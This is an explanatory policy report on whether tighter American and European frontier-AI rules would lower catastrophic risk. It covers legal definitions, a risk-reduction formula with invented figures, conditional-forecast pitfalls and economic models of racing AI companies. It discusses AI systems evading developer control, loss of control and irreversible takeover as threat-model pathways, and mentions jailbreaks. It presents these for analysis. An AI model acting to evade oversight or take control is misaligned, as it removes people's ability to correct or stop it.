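# Would tighter American and European AI rules reduce catastrophic risk? How to structure the question

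## What the question asks and what its terms mean

The European Union and several American states have laws for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Legislators wrote them partly out of concern that such a system could contribute to many deaths. It might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack, or escape its developer's control. The United States has no federal statute of this kind, but it has several competing bills and a voluntary accord. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump in September 2026, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

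Whether stricter law would make a catastrophe less likely has no single answer. Any answer has to specify the harm, the period, the rules the stricter law is compared with, and who enforces it. Public statements about AI danger often specify none of these. AP reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey about how large language models (LLMs) might help with biological weapons, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent for the year 2028. The two figures are compatible because they refer to different harms over different periods.

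The period matters because risk accumulates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model of competing AI companies, uses a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it hasn't already. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a probability of about 11 percent over a year. The period also determines whether a rule takes effect soon enough to matter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House of Representatives, would take effect only after 18 months. In Gan's main scenario, which is an illustration, not a forecast, AI also takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In that scenario, the law, apart from its emergency powers, would take effect at about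 the time the dangerous stretch ended.

"Tighter" needs a baseline, because a change that looks like tightening can still loosen the law in places. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would require outside evaluation of models but would also override some state laws, including California's, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft is stricter than no law, but whether it is stricter than California's depends on which duty is compared. Strictness also depends on enforcement. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and the heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The largest fine for one violation is therefore less than 0.2 percent of such a company's yearly revenue, and an order to withdraw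 its best model would presumably hurt it much more.

### How large a harm counts as catastrophic

Later American proposals borrow their definition of catastrophic risk from California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The bill defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Information that anyone could find elsewhere does not count.

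The statute's exact wording is worth checking because summaries shorten it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives the threshold as more than fifty deaths, but under the statute 51 serious injuries and no deaths would be enough. There is also nothing special about 50, since an earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, used 100.

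Anthropic's draft bill uses the same two figures for a different purpose. California uses them to define the dangers that a large developer must assess and write about. Under the draft, as Reuters describes it, the government could block a model's release or use only where the risk of that much harm is both foreseeable and imminent. The draft also lists fewer causes: biological weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's controls. Because the risk must be imminent, a model that might help with a weapon at some point in the next five years could meet California's definition but not the draft's.

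Researchers mostly have larger harms in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute sets its threshold at 100,000 deaths, about two thousand times California's. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples of catastrophe. Another threshold is irreversible AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs and people cannot take it back. This threshold need not involve a death count. Gan comes closest to it, defining catastrophe as "a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI" without specifying a number of victims. The most extreme threshold is extinction. Chin treats it as part of existential risk, a wider class that covers anything that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A permanent takeover that left people alive could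 also belong to that class.

Forecasters disagree about how much less likely extinction is than a smaller catastrophe. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered the period to 2100 and defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity. For engineered pathogens, forecasters with strong track records gave median estimates of 0.8 percent for catastrophe and 0.01 percent for extinction, a factor of 80 lower. The biorisk experts' medians were 3 percent and 1 percent, a difference of only a factor of three. A rule against engineered pandemics would reduce the risk of extinction a lot if the experts are right, but very little if the other group is.

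A rule can also lower one of these risks and leave another unchanged. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. Their median estimate of the annual risk of the 100,000-death epidemic rose to 1.25 percent. It fell back to 0.4 percent if governments required frontier models to stay proprietary, companies protected them against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. Even if these estimates are right, none of these measures would stop a model from evading its developer's controls while the company is using it internally, before release, so the risk of takeover by that route would be unchanged.

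From here on, catastrophic risk means the probability, over a stated period, of harm above a stated size. This excludes consumer harms such as biased loan decisions. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) propose a separate law for those harms in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*.

### The four parts of the question

A harm pathway is a sequence of steps by which AI could lead to mass harm. Chin breaks each pathway into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. (Chin uses "hazard" to mean a source of harm, while Gan uses it to mean a monthly rate. This report uses Gan's meaning from here on.) Before an agent can be released, someone has to want to release it, get useful answers from the model, obtain materials and succeed in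 a laboratory. Laying out these steps shows where a rule could interrupt them. The steps are harder to lay out for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot stop it in time. Chin separates a sudden version from a gradual one, and the gradual one may offer no obvious moment to intervene.

The baseline is whatever laws, company practices and government powers one expects to apply if nobody tightens the rules further. It keeps changing as state laws take effect. California's took effect in January 2026, New York's follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. The baseline also includes government powers outside AI law. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Reuters, although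 Congress had passed no AI law. Voluntary company measures count too. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. Such measures are the least certain part of the baseline, because nobody knows how long a voluntary delay would last under commercial pressure.

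A tightening is a specified legal change that adds a duty, a power or a penalty to the baseline. The minimal tightening is the smallest such change that would lower a stated risk by a stated amount. Asking for the smallest change prevents either side from resting its case on an extreme example, such as an ideal treaty or the clumsiest bill proposed. It also draws attention to the downsides of a rule, including any offset, which is risk that the rule itself adds, for instance by moving development to less careful companies.

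The last part is political. A shock is a sudden, widely noticed event that makes a danger more salient to the public and to lawmakers, and governments may then do what they previously refused to do. News of a capability can be enough. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Representative Lori Trahan wrote that the announcement of what Mythos, an Anthropic model, could do in cyberattacks had moved her to support a frontier AI bill. But lawmakers respond to the particular danger that a shock draws attention to. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Congress turned to chip exports after Nvidia's chief executive admitted an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Export controls, whatever their merits, do not test whether an American model is safe.

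The parts of the question depend on each other. Which tightening is minimal depends on the pathway, and how much it adds depends on the baseline. For example, a duty to hire auditors changes little at a company that already hires good ones. If governments would tighten the rules anyway after a small disaster, acting today mainly protects people in the months before it. That protection could be worth very little or nearly everything, depending on whether the first disaster is a small one. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California's definition. Someone concerned with extinction would see it as a shock rather than a catastrophe, and it might even lower the remaining risk if governments reacted well. After an irreversible takeover, governments would be unable to respond.

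### Whom the rules cover

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use computing power and money as proxies. Under California's SB 53, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and a large frontier developer also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Brookings counts roughly five to eight companies under the law. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the set of proposals behind its draft bill, would set the computing threshold at a tenth of that level and would also cover a company with little revenue that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. California's legislature conceded in the text of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose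 significant catastrophic risk.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the trained numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A company that keeps its weights to itself can repair a model after release, as companies have repeatedly done to stop a model from giving out dangerous material. Nobody can patch an open-weight model in the same way, according to slides published by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A stop order can end further distribution by the developer, but it can't remove the copies already on other people's machines. Open weights therefore limit a law's reach, which is the share of a risk that comes from developers or models the law can bind.

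### What a rule can require

Disclosure is the mildest form of rule. The developer must publish how it tests for dangerous abilities and what it does about them, and under SB 53 a large developer must also follow the plan it publishes. Incident reporting also requires the developer to tell the government when something has gone wrong. In California the deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Both kinds of rule give officials information they would otherwise lack. Neither limits how much risk a developer may take, so a company with a weak plan can still comply fully.

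In an outside audit, someone other than the developer checks the developer's work. A rule may require the auditor to check only whether the company followed its own plan, or to judge whether the model is acceptably safe, which is much harder to certify. Anthropic says in its framework that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. An audit also needs to have consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's proposal, in which the evaluator cannot block deployment, with Anthropic's, in which the government could block or reverse it.

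Proposals differ in how much of that power to stop a model they would give the government. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge. A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses California's thresholds and adds a category of "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The Secretary of Commerce could respond to such a risk by issuing an emergency order directly, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would shift the burden to developers by requiring them to obtain approval before release, according to Hashim and colleagues. If officials were unsure about a model, the MONITOR Act's licensing requirement would delay its release, while the other two proposals would leave it in use.

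Limits on speed or computing power apply even when no one has found a fault in a particular model. Amodei has asked Congress to bar developers from using a new frontier model to train its successors for 60 to 90 days, The National reports. The SAFE AI Act draft would let a federal office limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Such a limit can be a common rule, one that binds every competing developer at once. That matters a great deal in Gan's model, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. Gan finds that the voluntary accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because it provides for audits but does not limit speed.

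### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Economists' models of companies racing to develop AI can show whether a rule raises or lowers risk, and under what assumptions. The probability of disaster is an input to these models, so they cannot estimate it. Gan uses 75 percent, taken from another group's worked example, and also tries 25 percent.

Experiments can measure uplift, which is how much AI increases a person's ability to do a harmful task. Estimating risk from uplift also requires guessing how many people would try and how often they would succeed. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* bases these guesses on historical cases and expert judgement. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesize a pathogen as complex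 as influenza by ten percentage points, and a study of the practical steps of an attack also found significant results. Both figures are highly uncertain.

Legal texts specify each party's obligations, but only the conduct of companies and regulators can show whether anyone complies. Only forecasts directly quantify the effect of safeguards, though forecasters' knowledge can be badly out of date. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute study expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

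Evidence on the political part of the question comes from past disasters and the events of 2026. Past disasters show how far governments have gone after a shock, but in industries that changed more slowly than AI. The events of 2026 involve the technology and governments in question, but their effects are hard to separate because incidents with runaway AI agents, the Nvidia scandal and an election that gave Democrats both houses of Congress all happened within a few months of each other.

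## Writing the question as a calculation

The parts of the question fit into one line of arithmetic:

Risk reduction = Σ (baseline risk × reach × compliance × effectiveness) − offset

Σ means adding up the product in brackets for every harm pathway. Baseline risk is a pathway's risk if nobody tightens the rules, and reach is the share of that risk the law can cover. Compliance is the share of the risk within reach that comes from developers who follow the rule. Effectiveness is the fraction by which the rule lowers the risk from those developers. The offset is the risk the rule itself adds.

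Reach and compliance are shares of risk, not of companies. If four out of five developers obey a rule but the fifth accounts for 60 percent of the danger, compliance is 0.4, not 0.8. This matters because careful companies are probably the most likely to comply.

Nuclear engineers developed this style of reasoning. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 split a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They warn that the method suits machines whose possible failures engineers can list in advance, and that engineers cannot do this for general-purpose AI. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers, but there is no agreement on what that is.

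The published calculation most similar to the formula is in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026). For each way of misusing AI, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, once with AI and once without, then add up the differences. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, also estimate the risk without AI separately before estimating what AI adds. Both papers use "baseline" to mean a world without AI, while here it means a world with AI and with the laws and practices already expected, so figures from those papers need adjusting before they go into the formula.

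### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are made up. The harm is an event that kills at least 100,000 people, the period is ten years, and the rule is some package of testing and security duties.

| Pathway | Baseline risk | Reach | Compliance | Effectiveness | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 1.0% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.240 |
| Cyber | 0.6% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.067 |
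| Loss of control | 2.0% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.128 |

The reductions add up to 0.435 points. Subtracting an offset of 0.1 points leaves 0.335 points, or about 9 percent of the total risk of 3.6 percent. More than half of the benefit comes from the biological pathway because the rule works five times as well there, although loss of control accounts for more than half of the risk.

Changing one number at a time shows which guesses the answer depends on.

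| Change | Net reduction (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.335 |
| Compliance falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.118 |
| Compliance rises to 1.0 | 0.444 |
| Biological effectiveness falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.215 |
| Cyber effectiveness falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.302 |
| Loss-of-control effectiveness falls from 0.1 to 0 | 0.207 |
| Loss-of-control effectiveness rises to 0.5 | 0.847 |
| Offset falls from 0.1 to 0 | 0.435 |
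| Offset rises to 0.5 | −0.065 |

Because the factors multiply, halving any factor in a pathway has the same effect as halving another. Halving compliance reduces the net benefit most, because the example uses the same compliance figure in all three pathways. The net benefit then falls by about two thirds instead of half because the offset stays the same.

Halving each guess in turn is a slightly artificial test, though, because some guesses are much less certain than others. Compliance can't rise above 1. Effectiveness against loss of control could be zero or 0.5, and there is no track record to settle it. Changing that guess alone from zero to 0.5 raises the estimated reduction from 0.207 to 0.847 points. A fivefold error in the baseline risk of loss of control would change the reduction as much as a fivefold error in effectiveness.

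The rule would be harmful only if the offset exceeded 0.435 points, which means adding about 12 percent to the total risk. Two people who agree on every other number could still disagree about whether to pass the law because they estimate the offset differently.

### Why adding the pathways is only an approximation

The chance that at least one of several things happens is less than the sum of their chances, because more than one of them may happen. The difference hardly matters when the risks are small. If the three pathways in the example are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 3.56 percent instead of 3.6. If their risks were 30, 20 and 40 percent, the sum would be 90 percent, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 66 percent.

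Overlap is a bigger problem. An AI system that escapes its developer and then attacks a power grid could count as both loss of control and a cyberattack. Jackson and colleagues note that even the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, has many overlapping entries. Pathways can also interact. A would-be attacker who can't get help with a pathogen may turn to a cyberattack instead, and a calculation that treats each pathway separately would leave this out.

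A sum also leaves out whatever nobody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that one can add probabilities only across events that are separate and can be described, and that frontier AI fails the second condition. They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. This has a precedent in American terrorism insurance, where a government programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

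The omission makes the formula undervalue some rules more than others. A power to halt any dangerous model might help against a pathway that no one has imagined, but the formula leaves out that benefit. It undervalues a rule about DNA orders much less, because that rule would help with only one kind of harm.

### Counting the baseline twice

A baseline risk already accounts for the precautions that companies are expected to take, so the figure for a law's effectiveness should include only the reduction the law adds. Suppose that a safeguard halves the biological risk from any model that has it. If some companies are expected to use the safeguard anyway, a law requiring it everywhere would cut a baseline risk of 1.0 percent by less than half, leaving it above 0.5 percent.

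But suppose that companies responsible for 70 percent of the unprotected risk already use the safeguard. Then the unprotected risk must have been about 1.54 percent, and existing safeguards have reduced it to 1.0 percent. Extending them to all companies would reduce it to 0.77 percent. The law would therefore reduce the risk by 0.23 percentage points, less than half the reduction in the first calculation.

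Using a forecast can lead to the same mistake. Someone who puts the ten-year risk at 2 percent may be assuming that Congress will pass a law after the first bad accident. Subtracting the benefit of that law from the 2 percent would count it twice. Anyone using a forecast therefore has to ask what the forecaster assumed about future law.

### Risk given regulation and risk if governments regulate

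Forecasters might say that a catastrophe is more likely in futures with strict AI rules than in futures without them, even if the rules do no harm, because the same event can cause both the danger and the rules. For example, the theft of a leading model's weights would put a dangerous system into more hands and also frighten lawmakers into passing strict rules.

Another invented example uses the same harm and period as before. The probability of a shock is 0.3. The probability of a strong rule is 0.4 after a shock and 0.1 otherwise. Without the rule, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent after a shock and 2 percent otherwise. The rule cuts each risk by a quarter, to 6 percent after a shock and 1.5 percent otherwise.

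Out of 1,000 possible futures, 300 have a shock, and 120 of those get the rule. Of the 700 without a shock, 70 get it. Most of the 190 regulated futures have therefore had a shock. On average, 8.25 of the 190 end in catastrophe, or 4.3 percent, compared with 27 of the 810 unregulated futures, or 3.3 percent. The regulated futures end in catastrophe more often, even though the rule makes each of them safer than it would otherwise have been.

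The effect of the rule is the difference in risk between imposing it on all 1,000 futures and imposing it on none. The risk is 2.85 percent in the first case and 3.8 percent in the second, so the rule lowers it by 0.95 percentage points. Comparing regulated with unregulated futures instead makes the rule appear to raise the risk by one percentage point.

Statisticians write the first kind of probability as P(catastrophe | rule), the chance of a catastrophe given that one observes the rule. They write the second as P(catastrophe | do(rule)), the chance if someone brings the rule about. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out the mathematics for getting from one to the other. In this example, it is enough to compare the futures with a shock separately (6 percent against 8) from those without one (1.5 percent against 2). In practice, there may be other common causes that no one has listed,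 and these can also make a rule look better than it is. Competent governments may be more likely to pass AI laws and also better at containing epidemics, so regulated futures would look safer even if the laws did nothing.

### Can conditional markets guide policy?

People have long argued about whether governments can use conditional forecasts to decide what to do. The argument is mostly about prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if some event happens, so the price is an estimate of the event's probability. In a conditional market, traders get their money back unless a stated condition is met. In a set of slides called *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed comparing the price of a war contract if the United States moves troops with its price if it does not. He later called government by such markets "futarchy".

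The blogger dynomight objected in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that these markets have the same problems as observational studies. Dynomight's later post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, gives the example of a market on nuclear war, conditional on President Trump ordering a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of American and Russian forces shooting at each other, but also that a president who gave such an order might be in the mood for other risky moves. The price would combine the two. Dynomight credits a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with first stating the problem in full generality.

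Letting the market make the decision would keep officials' hidden motives out of it, but traders might still not bid what they believe. Dynomight illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. After a week of trading, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays a dollar per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better one to flip, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund, and if they discover that it always lands heads, the trader will win. Dynomight also offers a proof that no change to the payouts can make traders always bid what they believe, so long as low prices cancel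 the bets.

Someone then ran the coin market for real, and traders did bid coin B far above coin A. The prices were right by the close, after the organiser had revealed what kind of coin B was. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices in such cases are badly biased but thinks the cause is avoidable, because the bias appears only when new information comes out between the pricing and the decision. He advises deciding right after the prices are set and letting people with inside knowledge trade. If the decision date is uncertain, the market can include "wait" as an option each time. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that large distortions are rare anyway and suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes the market would have approved.

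Choosing at random is the cleanest fix, for the same reason that doctors randomise drug trials. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always picking the option with the best forecast can reward dishonest forecasts, while a rule that gives every option some chance of being chosen can reward honest ones. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* proposes cancelling the market 99.9 percent of the time and choosing at random in the remaining 0.1 percent. Only the random cases would pay out, so traders would have to price what the decision causes. Critics replied that this ties up a lot of money in bets that almost never count and makes manipulation cheap. The proposal's defenders think larger subsidies would solve both problems. It is harder to get around the objection that the scheme works only if the decision-maker agrees to take part. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes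 using such markets to make real decisions as a hard problem.

For AI law, Hanson's conditions look difficult to meet. Congress takes months over a bill, hears classified briefings that traders don't, and will not decide on a licensing regime by lottery. In legislation, new information normally arrives after traders set a price and before lawmakers decide. So Dynomight's more modest suggestion to treat conditional forecasts like observational statistics, as useful but not to be trusted alone, seems right here.

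According to *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021), estimates too biased to measure an effect accurately may still rank the options correctly if people tend to choose an action where it helps most. In the example of the shock, governments are most likely to regulate where the rule does the most good, but the conditional forecasts still put the options in the wrong order because the shock also raises the danger itself.

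Conditional questions can also help us find out why experts disagree, even if the probabilities aren't causal. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* recommends them for this purpose. If two people give different risks of catastrophe, we can ask each how their answer would change after a shock, or if half of all developers ignored the law. Their answers may show that they agree about the law but disagree about the developers.

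### The multiple-stage objection

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. The same reasoning would have put his chance of passing the last two at 25 percent, while prediction markets put it at 75 percent.

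Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses this case to argue that multiplying many uncertain steps tends to give answers that are too low. Each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have happened, and people find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned by then. They also overlook other routes to the same result and avoid extreme numbers, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable. Ten steps with a true probability of 0.9 each give a result of 35 percent, but a cautious forecaster who says 0.7 each time gets 3 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, concluded that the approach is "a doomed methodology" and that people shouldn't use it.

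Yudkowsky's other example was a blogger's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. The blogger, jefftk (2016), replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* that each of his probabilities did assume the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he saw only one plausible route to revival. He had wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add obstacles. He conceded that such estimates should be taken less seriously because it is hard to imagine a future in which several surprising things have already happened. But he thought that guessing the final number in one go was usually worse. Businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and he says this works fairly well.

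Both sides have a point that applies to the formula. Its definitions meet the first complaint in principle, since compliance is counted only within reach and effectiveness only where developers comply. But people may still be tempted to give middling answers. Someone who doubts that regulation works can split "compliance" into awareness, willingness, competence and honesty, assign 0.7 to each, and get 0.24. The same method gives a very high risk if someone who fears AI lists the things that must go right for it to be safe and assigns each a middling probability.

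Adding has the opposite weakness. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone who lists many pathways to an event and slightly overestimates each can get a total that is far too high. The formula multiplies within pathways and adds across them, so it is open to both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

Alternative routes are easier to handle. Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the stages an attacker must complete, but they treat the break-in stage differently because an attacker can use either a deceptive email or a software flaw. If each works 30 percent of the time, independently, the chance that at least one works is 51 percent. A rule that fully blocked one route would lower this to 30 percent, a cut of about two fifths. If the estimate left out the second route, the same rule would appear to stop the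 attack altogether.

Murray and colleagues use a range for each factor instead of a single number. A computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation. The resulting spread of possible answers can still mislead if the computer draws each factor independently when the factors are correlated.

Loss of control may be such a case. Suppose the 2 percent baseline risk and 0.1 effectiveness in the first example are averages over two equally likely possibilities. If AI systems are fairly easy to control, the risk is 0.2 percent and the rule removes a fifth of it. If they are very hard to control, the risk is 3.8 percent and the rule does nothing. The averages are unchanged, but the expected reduction falls from 0.128 percentage points to about 0.013. This error does not depend on the number of stages, and it makes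 the rule look better than it is. Jackson and colleagues note that Bayesian networks, diagrams of which factors depend on which, can represent such links. It is difficult to get experts to supply well-calibrated numbers for them.

### Rules that make later rules possible

Some rules do little on their own but make it easier to pass or enforce better ones. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds for dangerous abilities, which would trigger extra safeguards at every company. Outsiders could already use standard tests to partly check the cyber threshold, but no public body has the power to enforce it across companies. A law that only created an auditing body would prevent few catastrophes directly, but without such a body the thresholds would remain voluntary.

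The formula can include this kind of value through an added term, which is the change in the later rule's probability multiplied by the risk reduction that rule would bring. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reporting duty directly lowers the ten-year risk by only 0.02 points. It also raises the chance of a later licensing law from 0.2 to 0.4, and that law would lower the risk by 0.5 points. The indirect benefit is 0.1 points, five times the direct one. An analyst who also credits the licensing law with its full benefit and adds the two estimates counts that 0.1 twice.

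The term can also be negative. If lawmakers passed the reporting duty and then considered the matter settled, the chance of a licensing law might fall from 0.2 to 0.15. That would subtract 0.025 points and cancel the direct gain. A later rule also prevents nothing that happens before it takes effect. A weak law that sets up an inspectorate with trained staff could therefore be worth more than a somewhat stricter one that creates nothing later rules could use, but only if there is still time for those rules to take effect.

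## Economic models of racing AI companies under different rules

Suppose three AI companies are each worth $100 billion. One can finish its next model a month sooner, but hurrying adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. The expected loss to the companies is $3 billion, of which the company that hurries bears only $1 billion. If finishing early is worth $2 billion to that company, it will hurry, even though the three together lose more than they gain. If the $2 billion comes from customers who would otherwise have gone to the other two, the group gains nothing from hurrying.

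This invented example includes both forces that make competing companies go faster than they would jointly choose to. The first company to arrive wins a prize, and each company bears only part of the danger it creates. Both forces operate even if nobody is reckless or mistaken about the risk, and a common rule can counter both. But the $3 billion leaves out everyone who doesn't own shares, so the pace that suits the companies jointly may still be wrong for the public.

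### The original model

These models go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It imagines several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level. The teams' "enmity", e, measures how much they mind losing, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

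If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the probability of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(e × n) in equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice. The probability is zero once μ reaches e × n. With μ and e both equal to 1, it is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving e, the enmity between teams, lowers the two-team probability to zero. A higher μ also reduces the risk, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

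If each of the two teams learns its own capability, the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a weak team then knows that it can compete only by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk in their model was never lower with information about capabilities than without it, which weakens the case that disclosure will calm a race.

But this model doesn't include time. Every team chooses once, and then one of them wins, so the model can't be used to estimate the value of a month's delay.

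### Gan's model step by step

Gan's model adds a timeline. It follows three companies over the months of the takeoff, the period between automated machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists. The catastrophe is a loss of control during the takeoff that destroys the value of all three companies.

Each company divides its computing power among research into stronger models, safety research and paying customers. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the company does with it. Quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its speed, so halving the research share lengthens the takeoff by only about four months, to 22.1 months. Progress also accelerates, because better models do better research. The second half of the progress takes only about the last three months,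 and Gan places three quarters of the danger in that half.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard at any moment by e^(−S). A year of safety research at the 5 percent share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been without the research. At that rate, the research halves the hazard about every eight months, relative to that baseline. Knowledge gained early also reduces the hazard from every later model.

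The unprotected hazard has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability, no matter how long the gain takes. A company that goes slower has more safety knowledge when each new model arrives, but the state hazard from each model also has more months to build up.

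Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − exp(−H)

A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Halving that H lowers the probability to 50 percent, not 37.5 percent. When the risk is small, the probability is nearly proportional to H, so halving H lowers a 10 percent risk to about 5 percent.

A company then weighs the danger against what it would lose by waiting. Each month of delay reduces its payoff by 0.25 percent through ordinary discounting and also loses it ground in the race. A company that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three were level. Companies bound by a common rule would accept another month of delay if it lowered H by 0.0025, but a racing company would accept it only if it lowered H by 0.083,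 33 times as much.

| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
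| Four companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The first row is an input. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then set how strongly a head start affects the prize to match that assumption. The model therefore shows what else would follow if there were an 18-month race, but it doesn't predict one.

The common rule in the third row is close to a halt. It works only because the supply of chips keeps growing. After 69 months of doubling, 0.06 percent of a company's computing power is more than all it had at the start. The model does not cover whether investors would keep paying for chips at that rate through nearly six years of almost frozen research. The rule maximises the companies' joint payoff, which leaves out what customers lose by waiting and what a catastrophe would do to anyone else.

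### How much of the race is due to the prize

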